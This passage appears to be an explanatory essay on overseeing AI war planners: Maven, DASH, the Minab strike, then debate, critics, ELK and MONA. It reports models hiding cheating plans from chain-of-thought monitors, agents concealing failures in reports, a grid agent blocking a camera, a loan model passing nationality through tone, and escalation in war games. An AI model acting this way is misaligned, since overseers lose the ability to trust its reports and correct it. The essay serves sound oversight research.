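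New targets also appeared. In guidance issued in January 1991, Cheney directed the military to plan for nuclear operations against countries that could develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Strategic Command put China back into the SIOP in 1998, after it had been out for sixteen years. Some of these additions may have been justified, but they gave the planners new reasons to keep weapons they no longer needed for the old list.

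Miller did get an attack into the plan that could use about 20 missiles instead of 900. What such an attack would achieve remained unclear. Kaplan told Stover about an exercise in the Obama administration in which Russia used a small nuclear weapon against NATO forces. The cabinet secretaries' deputies recommended fighting on with conventional weapons. The secretaries insisted on a nuclear reply to preserve American credibility, but they could not say where to aim it.

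## What changes when the planner is an AI system

In Omaha, officers made most of the choices and computers did the arithmetic. Some AI tools that the American military now uses also propose choices, such as what to attack and with which weapons. A person then approves the proposal or asks for another.

More than 100,000 people use the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, according to a Pentagon official cited in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the system works. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. An officer can then have it list targets by type, rank them by importance, pick the unit best placed to strike each one, and draft a course of action with an attack route and munitions.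 After a strike, it can process the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the campaign against Iran that began on February 28, 2026. Officers were supposed to review every target before anyone ordered a strike.

Accounts differ on how much of this work was done by Claude, the Anthropic language model then built into Maven. The Decoder reported that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that it did not directly create targets but helped identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. The two accounts may be closer than they look, since a point of interest can become a target once an officer accepts it.

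Thunderforge is closer to the SIOP in purpose. In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit gave Scale AI a prototype contract for it, with Anduril and Microsoft supplying other software (DefenseScoop, 2025). The first users were to be the American commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific. Its intended uses include campaign development, allocating resources across a theater, and strategic assessment (Defense One, 2025). The Indo-Pacific staff planned to use its tools in an annual exercise against a simulated enemy, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*.

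### Human and AI plans compared

The Air Force has published figures on how well AI tools plan, though for much smaller problems than a campaign. In 2025 it ran three experiments called DASH, in which military staff and companies' software worked on the same kinds of battle problem. In the second, the staff had to decide how to strike a set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. The third added unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

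| Experiment | Human staff | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-2 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH-3 | About 19 minutes, 48 percent of plans viable | Under a minute, 97 percent viable for the best tool |

Major General Robert Claude gave the DASH-2 speeds in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He added that some of the AI plans would not have worked because of subtle mistakes, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software was about as accurate as the humans. Both accounts can be true because the human plans also had errors.

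An AI planner can produce more solutions than a reviewer has time to read. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Reading 6,000 at one a minute would take 100 hours. One algorithm's recommendations were valid 70 percent of the time, and at that rate 1,800 of the 6,000 would be faulty. Nobody needs to read them all, but a person or program has to pick the few that reach the commander, and an overseer should ask how those are chosen.

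DASH-3 gave the better result for AI, but Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) explains why the gap between 97 and 48 percent is hard to interpret. The Air Force, which is developing these tools, scored the plans itself. The 97 percent figure is for the best of several tools, whose developers had cleaned up all the data and translated the written briefing beforehand. The humans had to read about 20 pages under deliberate time pressure, and most were trained for air operations rather than the mix of problems they faced. Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the project, pointed out most of these limits and said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

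The DASH-3 simulation also could not fully include weather, which had caused the example of a subtle error in DASH-2. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, explains that people introduced weather by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. The test may therefore have provided little evidence of whether the tools still chose the wrong sensor.

The results show that an AI planner can beat a hurried staff at drafting workable plans, and the tools have had more than a year to improve, so an overseer should not count on finding blunders. But a plan counted as "viable" if it would work for the commander's stated purpose. Nobody scored the purpose itself, so an overseer could still have had much to contest even if every plan had been viable.

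### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign against Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other counts are slightly higher. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, so most of the public evidence comes from satellite images, missile fragments, video and anonymous officials.

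That evidence fairly consistently identifies outdated target data as the main error. Just Security reports that a preliminary military inquiry found that American forces were likely responsible and that the target's coding was out of date. The building had once been part of a military base. In 2019 an analyst noticed that it had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. The Decoder adds that the building went through several reviews without anyone updating the database, and that the images in use were seven years old.

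It is less clear whether anyone ignored a warning. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* makes that claim in its headline, but also quotes a source who said that the findings never reached the database. If the source is right, the officers never received a warning they could ignore. In that case, the military needs to connect its systems, and disciplining the officers would not prevent another such strike.

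The largest dispute is over the software's role in the strike. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause. Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reported that the compound was probably on a target list that analysts had compiled over decades, and that AI might have caught the mistake. By the autumn, reports were implicating Maven. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) describes an unreleased review that blamed old intelligence, cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Maven.

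These reports are consistent if people created the false record and the software passed it on. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of American coverage, reports that some staff at Central Command, which directed the campaign, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence. If both statements are accurate, the approval depended on a check that nobody was making.

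Speed may have made the review of the Minab target more superficial, but it did not make a review impossible. Critics often cite Minab as a case of quick approval, and the campaign did hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. But the school was a fixed target, and the military had seven years to check it again. Albergotti's sources also described a human review in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would have taken 167 hours of work, which is a long day for about 15 people.

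Without understanding how Maven ranks targets, a reviewer short of time could have asked for the date of the newest image behind each target and started with the oldest. In an assumption register, the entry for the school would have shown a seven-year-old photograph as its source. To fill in the entry's owner column, the intelligence agency, Central Command and Palantir would have had to argue before the war, instead of after it, about who was responsible.

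Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up this kind of error. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, criticized the targeting systems' objective, which was to generate as many high-value targets as possible. He thought leaders confused the pace of strikes with progress toward winning, and the same criticism could be made of SIOP-62.

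### No list of planning factors

A critic of SIOP-63 could ask for the dud rate and learn that one officer wanted 5 percent and another 2 percent. A language model, however, contains billions of numbers that training has adjusted, and none of them is labeled as the chance that an enemy will retaliate. If an estimate of that chance affects the plan, it is spread across the model, and an overseer can't read it directly.

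Some premises are still written down. The tools in DASH-3 worked from a briefing that included the commander's intent and spreadsheets of each weapon's chance of defeating a target, and an overseer could contest those figures as the Navy contested SAC's. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) suggests where to look for other premises. It treats an AI agent as a model plus a "harness", the surrounding software that supplies the model's instructions, documents, memory and tools and determines when the model tries again. A rule in the harness that discards any plan above a certain cost will shape the result as firmly as the ground rules of September 1960 did. An overseer should therefore ask for the instructions, the documents, the record of tool use and the exact version of the model.

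The Pentagon's purchasing rules do not reliably produce this material. Lugo and Davis (2026) traced an imaginary AI program through the department's main process for buying software in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* and compared it with an ordinary software program. The rules covered cybersecurity well but gave weak or no direction on training data, tracing a model's behavior to its origins, and when to retrain it. Because the AI program was imaginary, a real office might do better on its own initiative.

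The model version matters because a new model can introduce new premises. When the government barred Anthropic from military work, other companies' models had to take over Claude's role in Maven. In Omaha, a change in the weather factor would have gone through a committee, with any dissents recorded in an appendix. Changing the model can alter many such judgements at once, while the guidance and the data look the same.

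### Reasons that may not be the real ones

General Power's staff could not always explain a figure, whereas an AI planner can produce a fluent explanation for every step of a plan, and will produce another if the overseer dislikes the first. But these explanations may have little to do with what determined the choice.

Researchers at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions, first without and then with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 percent of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent. Both models are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

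Training can make the problem worse. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks and penalized it when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat, for instance by making the tests pass without solving the problem. With enough of this training, the model largely stopped mentioning such plans but went on cheating. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the cheating had mostly stopped. The same could happen on a smaller scale if an organization rejects plans because their stated reasons are embarrassing and the developers then train the planner on those rejections.

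The true cause of a planner's choice matters when the overseer is relying on the planner's judgement, for instance that a particular ally will stay in a coalition. If the stated reasons for that belief are not the ones that produced it, refuting them won't change the plan, and the planner may supply new ones. But the true cause does not always matter. A certificate of optimality is valid however the planner found the plan, and a good argument for closing a road is good even if something else led the planner to propose it.

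An AI planner's account of its results needs the same caution. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that AI agents sometimes write reports that conceal failures. Zhu and Cai therefore want people to check an agent's success against evidence other than its own account. There may be little such evidence for a war plan, so known cases, such as Hiroshima for SIOP-62, are more valuable.

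### Running the plan again with different inputs

An AI planner is much easier to contest than SAC was in one respect, because it can redo a plan much faster. SIOP-63 took eight months, so its critics could at most have asked for twenty targets to be reworked. At the speed reported for DASH-2, software could draft 1,000 plans in under 15 minutes. A campaign plan would take far longer, but an overseer could still request many more runs than were possible in 1962.

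An overseer can adapt the Anthropic experiment to review a plan. Suppose an AI planner recommends evacuating a coastal town by road instead of by sea, and chooses the road in 900 of 1,000 runs with the same inputs. The overseer then moves the storm 12 hours earlier, and the planner still chooses the road 880 times. Next the overseer raises the share of households without a car from 5 to 15 percent, and the planner chooses the road only 300 times. The estimate of car ownership is clearly the one to contest. If the plan justified the road mainly by the storm's timing, the overseer also has good reason to doubt that explanation.

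The first 1,000 runs are needed because AI systems often give different answers to the same question. Chance could easily explain the drop from 900 to 880, but not the drop to 300. With only 20 runs of each version, a fall from 18 to 16 would be almost no evidence of a real difference between them.

If the planner sometimes sends people by road and sometimes by sea on identical inputs, the guidance probably does not specify which route to use, and the overseer can specify it. Agreement between runs is harder to interpret, because even a thousand runs of one model share whatever that model learned. Their agreement is no more independent than that of SAC and Study 2009, which had drawn on the same earlier plans. Reruns can also test only the premises that somebody thinks to change.

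### What language models assume in war games

War games can reveal premises that nobody put into the instructions. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight fictional countries for 14 turns. They tested five models, each in three scenarios: an invasion, a cyberattack and a neutral one with no initial conflict. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and most did so even in the neutral scenario. They tended to build up arms, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Some of their written justifications relied on deterrence or the advantage of striking first, though nobody had told the models to hold those views.

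Those models were not compared with human players. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) put 214 national security experts through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had language models simulate the same teams. The experts and the models broadly agreed but differed on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. Describing some of the simulated players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the results. One sentence of guidance from an overseer, such as "avoid escalation", may therefore not remove a premise from a plan.

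Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games, and no model chose to surrender. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when the game had a deadline. A person who mentions a deadline to an AI planner only to organize the work could unintentionally change the strategy it proposes.

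These games do not show what a current model would recommend to a real government. They offered nuclear weapons as a move on a menu, had no real casualties, and may have led models to treat winning as the goal by including an opponent and a score. Still, the results differ enough between models and settings that an overseer should run the planner's own model through a neutral scenario and record the assumptions behind its choices. Kaysen had to infer from the finished plan that SAC expected the Soviets to attack cities whatever the United States did, but an overseer can look for a comparable assumption in an AI planner before it produces a plan.

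The same test is advisable for the simulations used to judge a plan. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that an Air Force official expects AI to transform the service's war games. If one model writes the plan and also plays the enemy, the simulated enemy will tend to behave as the plan assumes.

### How people review the work of AI systems

All these checks depend on people who keep looking for faults in a planner that is usually right. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task with a national security setting. Some received advice from an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust the advice slightly. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory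 course on AI might therefore make some reviewers more likely to trust the planner too much.

Experts also take shortcuts when they check an AI system's work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers who supervise AI agents at work. Besides inspecting finished code, the developers set limits in advance, planned with the agent and watched it run. But they found the agents' code hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. The researchers conclude that developers settle for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, so the study can't show how common these habits are. It does show that some people take shortcuts even when they have the skills to check the work, and a cabinet officer reviewing a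 campaign plan has no tests to run.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI also makes people worse at supervising it. People who approve one request after another stop reading closely ("approval fatigue"). People who see an AI system's answer before forming their own view are more likely to accept it. And people who no longer do a task gradually lose the ability to judge it. Their position paper draws on research of uneven strength, some of it early, but the second problem is easy to guard against. Reviewers can write down what they would expect a good plan to contain before they open the one they have to approve.

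Trust can also grow faster than the evidence for it. One lieutenant in DASH-3 was skeptical at first, but trusted the system more after finding some of the AI plans to be "about 80% solutions". Her greater trust is sensible if she goes on to find the missing 20 percent. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that Air Force leaders and operators will need new doctrine and training to become comfortable with AI agents. The training should include plans with known faults, so that the Air Force can measure whether people still find the faults.

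Lost skill is the hardest of these problems to reverse. As Blackburn saw in 1960, officers learned to judge the war plan by helping to write it. When software writes the first draft, every service can lose that training at once. Mitchell and colleagues want organizations to protect their staff's expertise deliberately. For a planning staff, that could mean writing some plans without AI every year, even though those plans will take longer and may well be worse.

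## Using other AI systems to find a plan's weak points

When Franklin Miller's team reviewed the war plan, specialists at the Defense Intelligence Agency told them that the thresholds for railway bridges were arbitrary. The overseer of an AI planner may have no specialists who can follow the plan, but can ask a second AI system to look for similar faults. This is a form of scalable oversight, a set of methods that let people or weaker AI systems judge the work of a system that is better than they are at the task. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on mathematics, programming and factual questions, because they need to know the right answer to score the judge. Nobody knows the right answer for a campaign plan, so the results apply to one only by analogy.

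### Asking why the plan does one thing and not another

The reviewer can start by asking "Why A rather than B?", where A is part of the plan and B is what the reviewer expected. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) turns this question into a constraint that the planner must produce a new plan that includes B. The reviewer then compares it with the original. The paper lists seven kinds of question, such as why the plan uses an action, why it does one thing before another, and why it acts at one time rather than an hour later.

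Suppose an aid agency has to get 40 tonnes of supplies to a village. It has four trucks, each of which weighs 8 tonnes empty and can carry 10 tonnes. The planner sends all four by a mountain road, and they arrive after five hours. A reviewer who knows the area asks why they don't take the two-hour route over the river bridge. The reviewer makes the planner use the bridge, and in the new plan the last supplies arrive after 18 hours. Comparing the plans shows that each truck now carries only 2 tonnes and makes five trips, because the planner's data give the bridge a weight limit of 10 tonnes.

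The reviewer had thought the limit was 20 tonnes, because engineers strengthened the bridge in the spring. The dispute about routes is now about the bridge's weight limit, which a call to the highways office can settle. If the reviewer is right, full trucks can cross and everything arrives in two hours. If the engineers strengthened some other bridge, the reviewer can drop the objection.

Finding the premise on which planner and reviewer differ is called model reconciliation. The survey *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) describes it as changing the user's understanding of the problem until the plan looks good to them. An overseer also needs a way to correct the planner, since the planner may be the one with the wrong bridge limit. The survey describes this opposite approach too, which adds the user's constraints to the planner's model.

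General Taylor asked a question of this type in 1961, about leaving China out of an attack, but he got only general arguments in reply. If the staff had been required to write a version of the plan that left out China, Kennedy could have compared how many weapons each version would use and how many deaths it would cause.

The comparison is only useful if little else changes. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) warns that the forced plan may differ from the original in ways unrelated to the question. If the planner also changes the drivers and the departure time, the reviewer can't isolate the effect of the bridge. Comparing large plans also requires a summary of the important differences, and somebody has to decide which ones are important.

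This research mostly concerns planners that search a formal model, where the forced plan is as good as the search can make it. A language model, however, might write a weak version of B and so make A look better than it is. The overseer can guard against this by having a different system write B from the same data.

### Asking a second model for flaws

A reviewer needs an alternative in mind to ask a contrastive question, but not to use an AI critic. The critic receives the guidance, the plan and the data, and returns a list of alleged flaws.

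Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's solutions to programming and logic problems. The judge was given either the strong model's defense of its answer alone or that defense and a critic's response. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. Further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable benefit, so an overseer who is short of time can stop after one critique.

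The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the three successes also involved the most capable models. But an overseer can test for both conditions in advance by giving the critic and the reviewers old plans with known faults.

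The main drawback is false alarms. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight models could find errors in 237 physics solutions written by other AI systems. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, flagged 73 percent of the flawed solutions and only 4 percent of the sound ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 97 percent of the flawed solutions but also 92 percent of the sound ones. On average, the eight models identified the exact step of the first error in only 26 percent of the flawed solutions.

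Even the best of these rates would produce too many false alarms on a long plan. If 10 of a plan's 1,000 steps were faulty, and a critic did as well on each step as Fable 5 did on each solution, it would find about 7 of the faults and raise 39 false alarms. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), a report on automatic checks in educational software, describes the same problem in practice, where a false-alarm rate of 1 percent is enough for false alarms to far outnumber real failures once those become rare.

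The overseer can shorten the list of flaws to check by asking only for those that would change the plan. *PRISM* (2026), which tested AI systems as reviewers of scientific papers, gives some reason to expect this to work. One system invented about 4 percent of the flaws it listed and another about 16 percent, but every invented flaw was minor. Some systems also caught more critical flaws than the human reviewers did.

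An overseer should not tell the critic that anyone has approved the result. Yeadon and colleagues gave models solutions with wrong final answers and said those answers were known to be correct. Fable 5 flagged 19 percent of these solutions, compared with 83 percent of the same solutions when it saw no reference answer. A critic that is told experts have confirmed the planner's forecast may likewise miss errors it would otherwise flag.

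An overseer who has a simulation of the plan can test a critic's claim by making the recommended change in the simulation. Canale and Soulis (2026) did this in *ReplayRCA* with 62 failed runs in which AI agents had handled refunds, recalls and stock for an imaginary online shop. For each run, another model read the whole record and replaced one action. The researchers then restored the shop to that moment and let the original agent carry on. They also reran the agent from the same point without the change, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try by luck. The best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51 percentage points, though the differences among the models were too small to rank them. For 5 of the 62 runs, no model found a repair.

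These critics knew that the run had failed, but an overseer has to approve a plan before its outcome is known. When GPT-6.1 Sol had to monitor the same runs in progress and intervene before an irreversible action, its effect dropped from 45 points to 31. Three other models showed no significant drop. An overseer should still test a critic on a mixture of good and bad plans, without telling it which are which.

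### Letting two models argue

When a single AI system criticizes a plan, it has no opponent to point out its mistakes. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable AI systems debate, with a person as judge. One defends a claim, for example that a plan can evacuate a town in a day, and the other disputes part of it. The defender supports that part with smaller claims, the opponent disputes one of those, and they continue until the disagreement is narrow enough for the judge to settle.

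*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. The opponent says a function returns the wrong value. The defender traces the calculation, and the opponent objects to a step that relies on a library of existing code. The defender cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the installed version is different. The judge then only has to look up the version, without needing to understand the program.

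Lying should be harder than refuting a lie in such a debate, because a false claim must rest on at least one other false claim. The liar has to defend whichever part the opponent attacks, and the opponent only has to expose one falsehood that the judge can recognize. If the town can't be evacuated in a day, a debater who claims it can must eventually misstate a fact such as the number of buses.

This reasoning assumes that the opponent can find the false part. Sometimes neither debater can, which researchers call the obfuscated-arguments problem. For example, a quick test can show that the product of two very large primes is not itself prime, without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can still claim that the number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and assert that no range contains a factor. Both debaters know from the test that at least one of these assertions is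 false, but the opponent would have to find a factor to show which, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. A plan that rests on hundreds of plausible forecasts could likewise contain a mistake that neither the planner nor its opponent can locate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues addressed this problem with prover-estimator debate. The prover divides the claim into parts, and its opponent, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true instead of looking for the flaw. The prover then picks a part and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that part. The prover earns points only if it is right about the direction, and the points are proportional to the estimator's error. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities.

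Suppose one of an argument's ten parts is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator can say that exactly one is false and give each part a 90 percent chance of being true. The prover can only guess, and will probably pick a true part, for which the estimate is just 10 points too low. If the prover hides the flaw again among ten smaller parts, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover gains almost nothing, so a flaw that nobody can find counts against the side that made the argument, which in a review is the planner.

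The estimator can also defeat some correct arguments by giving low probabilities to many of their parts. An honest prover is therefore sure to win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in its parts would not overturn it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) makes this condition an explicit rule. The opponent may object that an argument is too sensitive to such errors, and the defender loses if the objection is right.

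The paper's example is a claim that depends on whether most studies support it. If the defender says that 66 of 99 studies do, but fewer than half actually do, then at least 17 of the 66 are misdescribed. An opponent who checks ten of the 66 at random has a better than 95 percent chance of catching one. If the defender instead says that 50 of the 99 support the claim, a single misdescribed study could reverse the result, and without the new rule the opponent might have to check all 50.

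An overseer can use the rule without staging a debate. If the case for a plan depends on 20 separate judgements all being right, one mistake ruins it, and a reviewer who checks one judgement at random has a 5 percent chance of finding that mistake. The overseer can send such a plan back and ask for one that would survive a few errors, perhaps by keeping a reserve. The overseer will sometimes reject a good plan this way. Li and colleagues proved that no debate rules can do fundamentally better unless they assume something about how human judgements work.

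These guarantees are theorems about idealized debaters. An early version of the prover-estimator paper also had an error in its main result, which Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected.

### How well debate works in practice

Early experiments gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about a text. In 2023 and 2024, debate helped when the debaters had read a text that the judge could not see, but much less when everyone had the same information.

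*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on human judges. Its 507 participants chose between two statements about little-known developments in science and technology. In the main experiment, they chose again after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and the share who chose correctly rose from 41 to 58 percent. A single AI advocate arguing for one answer produced no improvement.

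This gain is real, but random guessing would have been right half the time. About half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic, and debate mainly corrected some of the resulting errors. When the researchers asked about a related point that the debate had not covered, the improvement was not statistically significant. Combining several judges' weighted votes worked better, raising accuracy from 46 to 65 percent, so an overseer with a staff should probably have more than one person read the debate.

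Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI system is riskier. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. Most of the other AI judges gained little or nothing.

Debaters can also learn to exploit the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trained a model to solve mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and the solver's best accuracy was 74.7 percent instead of 72.6. But this worked only after the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. Before that, the critic had written longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favored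 length. A human reviewer may also be swayed by the length of a forty-page critique. The drawback of a word limit is that some real flaws take more than 150 words to explain.

### How wide a gap the overseer can bridge

Most of these experiments fix the difference in ability between judge and planner. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) varied it by having language models of different strengths play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent. They measured ability with Elo ratings, the chess rating system, in which a player rated 400 points above another should win about ten games out of eleven. The table gives their estimates of how often oversight succeeds when the opponent's general rating is 400 points higher than the overseer's.

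| Game | The overseer's task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater has the right answer | 51.7 percent |
| Mafia | Identify the secret enemy in a group of players | 13.5 percent |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden fault that the opponent planted in a program | 10.0 percent |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping its developer in a simulated crisis | 9.4 percent |

Debate has by far the highest figure, but a judge who picked a side at random would score 50 percent. The other figures are estimates from fitted curves and already assume the best use of intermediate overseers, where each model checks a slightly stronger one. This method works only if every check succeeds, and three independent checks that each succeed 80 percent of the time will all succeed only 51 percent of the time. The estimated rates are lower for larger gaps in capability.

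The models in these games are now old, and the games are crude. In the programming game, the stronger models were more likely to plant a fault that worked, but they were no better at hiding it. The percentages are therefore a poor forecast for any real planner, but they fell as the capability gap grew, which is a reason to measure that gap before relying on a reviewer.

Studies from 2026 suggest that a capable critic can partly make up for a judge being weaker than the planner. Kenton and colleagues found that the solver learned to fool a weaker judge sooner, but an extra round of debate compensated. In one of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve 62.5 percent of the logic puzzles and the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, only 12.5 percent, yet the critic improved the judge's score by 14 points. In one of the pairings where the critic made no difference, the two models were much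 closer in ability. The judge may therefore be far weaker than the planner if the critic is strong and the judge can check what it says. But the overseer then depends on a critic about as capable as the planner, and such a critic is likely to resemble the planner.

### When the critic has the planner's blind spot

A second reviewer adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly correlated. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from an earlier study, so the comparison is rough.

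Suppose the planner and the critic would each overlook 30 percent of the flaws in a plan. If their oversights are independent, 9 percent of the flaws escape both. At a correlation of 0.2, about 13 percent do. At 0.77, about 25 percent do, compared with 30 percent without the critic.

GPT-4o is an old model, but newer ones may be more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. If that trend has continued, critics are becoming less independent while overseers' need for them grows.

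An overseer can choose a critic from a different developer and measure its independence by planting faults in old plans, giving the plans to both the planner and the critic, and counting the faults that both miss. Giving the critic different evidence may help even more. A second model from any developer would probably have accepted the school in Minab as a target too if it had seen only the seven-year-old image, but even a copy of the first model might have flagged the target if it had been given a recent photograph.

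### A plan that would fool the sensors

An overseer who can't follow a plan's reasoning may prefer to look only at what the plan would achieve. Suppose a planner can predict what the camera in each relief depot will show next week, and the aid agency approves the plan whose predicted pictures show the fullest shelves. One plan fills the shelves with food, while another stacks empty boxes in front of the camera. Both predictions are accurate, but the pictures look the same, so the agency can't tell which plan to choose.

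*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, sets out this problem. The planner's calculations may well represent that the boxes are empty, but extracting that information is difficult. The agency could train the planner to answer questions such as "Is there food in the depot?" But people can grade the answers only in cases they can check. In those cases, a system that reports the truth gets full marks, but so does one that reports what a person would believe after seeing the pictures. Their answers differ only when the camera is fooled, which is when the agency needs the truth.

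Extra cameras help until a plan fools them too. A certificate of optimality doesn't help if the plan was optimized for what the camera shows. A critic might help if it noticed the boxes and could point to evidence that doesn't depend on the camera, such as an unpaid invoice from the food supplier. But a critic with the same training as the planner may also report what people would believe, rather than what is true.

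*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studied a small version of the problem. A simulated agent on a grid earned a point for each of two boxes it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera's view and push in both boxes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reexamined *MONA*'s published data, in which the trained agent cheated 91.5 percent of the time.

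Ordinary training rewards an agent for everything its actions lead to, so it can learn to take an innocent-looking step that brings reward later in a way nobody foresaw. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", rewards each step separately, according to how useful an overseer expects it to be without seeing what it leads to. Blocking the camera then earns no reward unless the overseer can see a good reason for it. In the published data, agents trained this way never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9 percent of the time.

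The method also worked on language models. One had to summarize loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on each loan from its own summary. With ordinary training, it learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, and the monitor did not notice. With MONA, nationality had no effect on its decisions. But the cheating returned when the researchers based approval on how the loan decisions turned out, so approval has to depend on whether a step seems sensible beforehand.

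MONA is a method for training planners, but a reviewer can apply the same rule to a finished plan. Before anyone looks at the predicted result, the reviewer asks what each important step is for and approves it only if the reason makes sense. A reviewer following this rule would reject the step "Put the empty boxes in front of the camera". The rule does not protect against a single step with a convincing but false justification, and an AI planner's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

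The rule also excludes good steps that nobody understands. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought the move was a blunder and realized it was brilliant only after the game. A planner limited to moves that people approve in advance would probably never have played it. An overseer can use the final score to judge a disputed strategy in Go, but can't trust any score for a plan that might deceive its own sensors.

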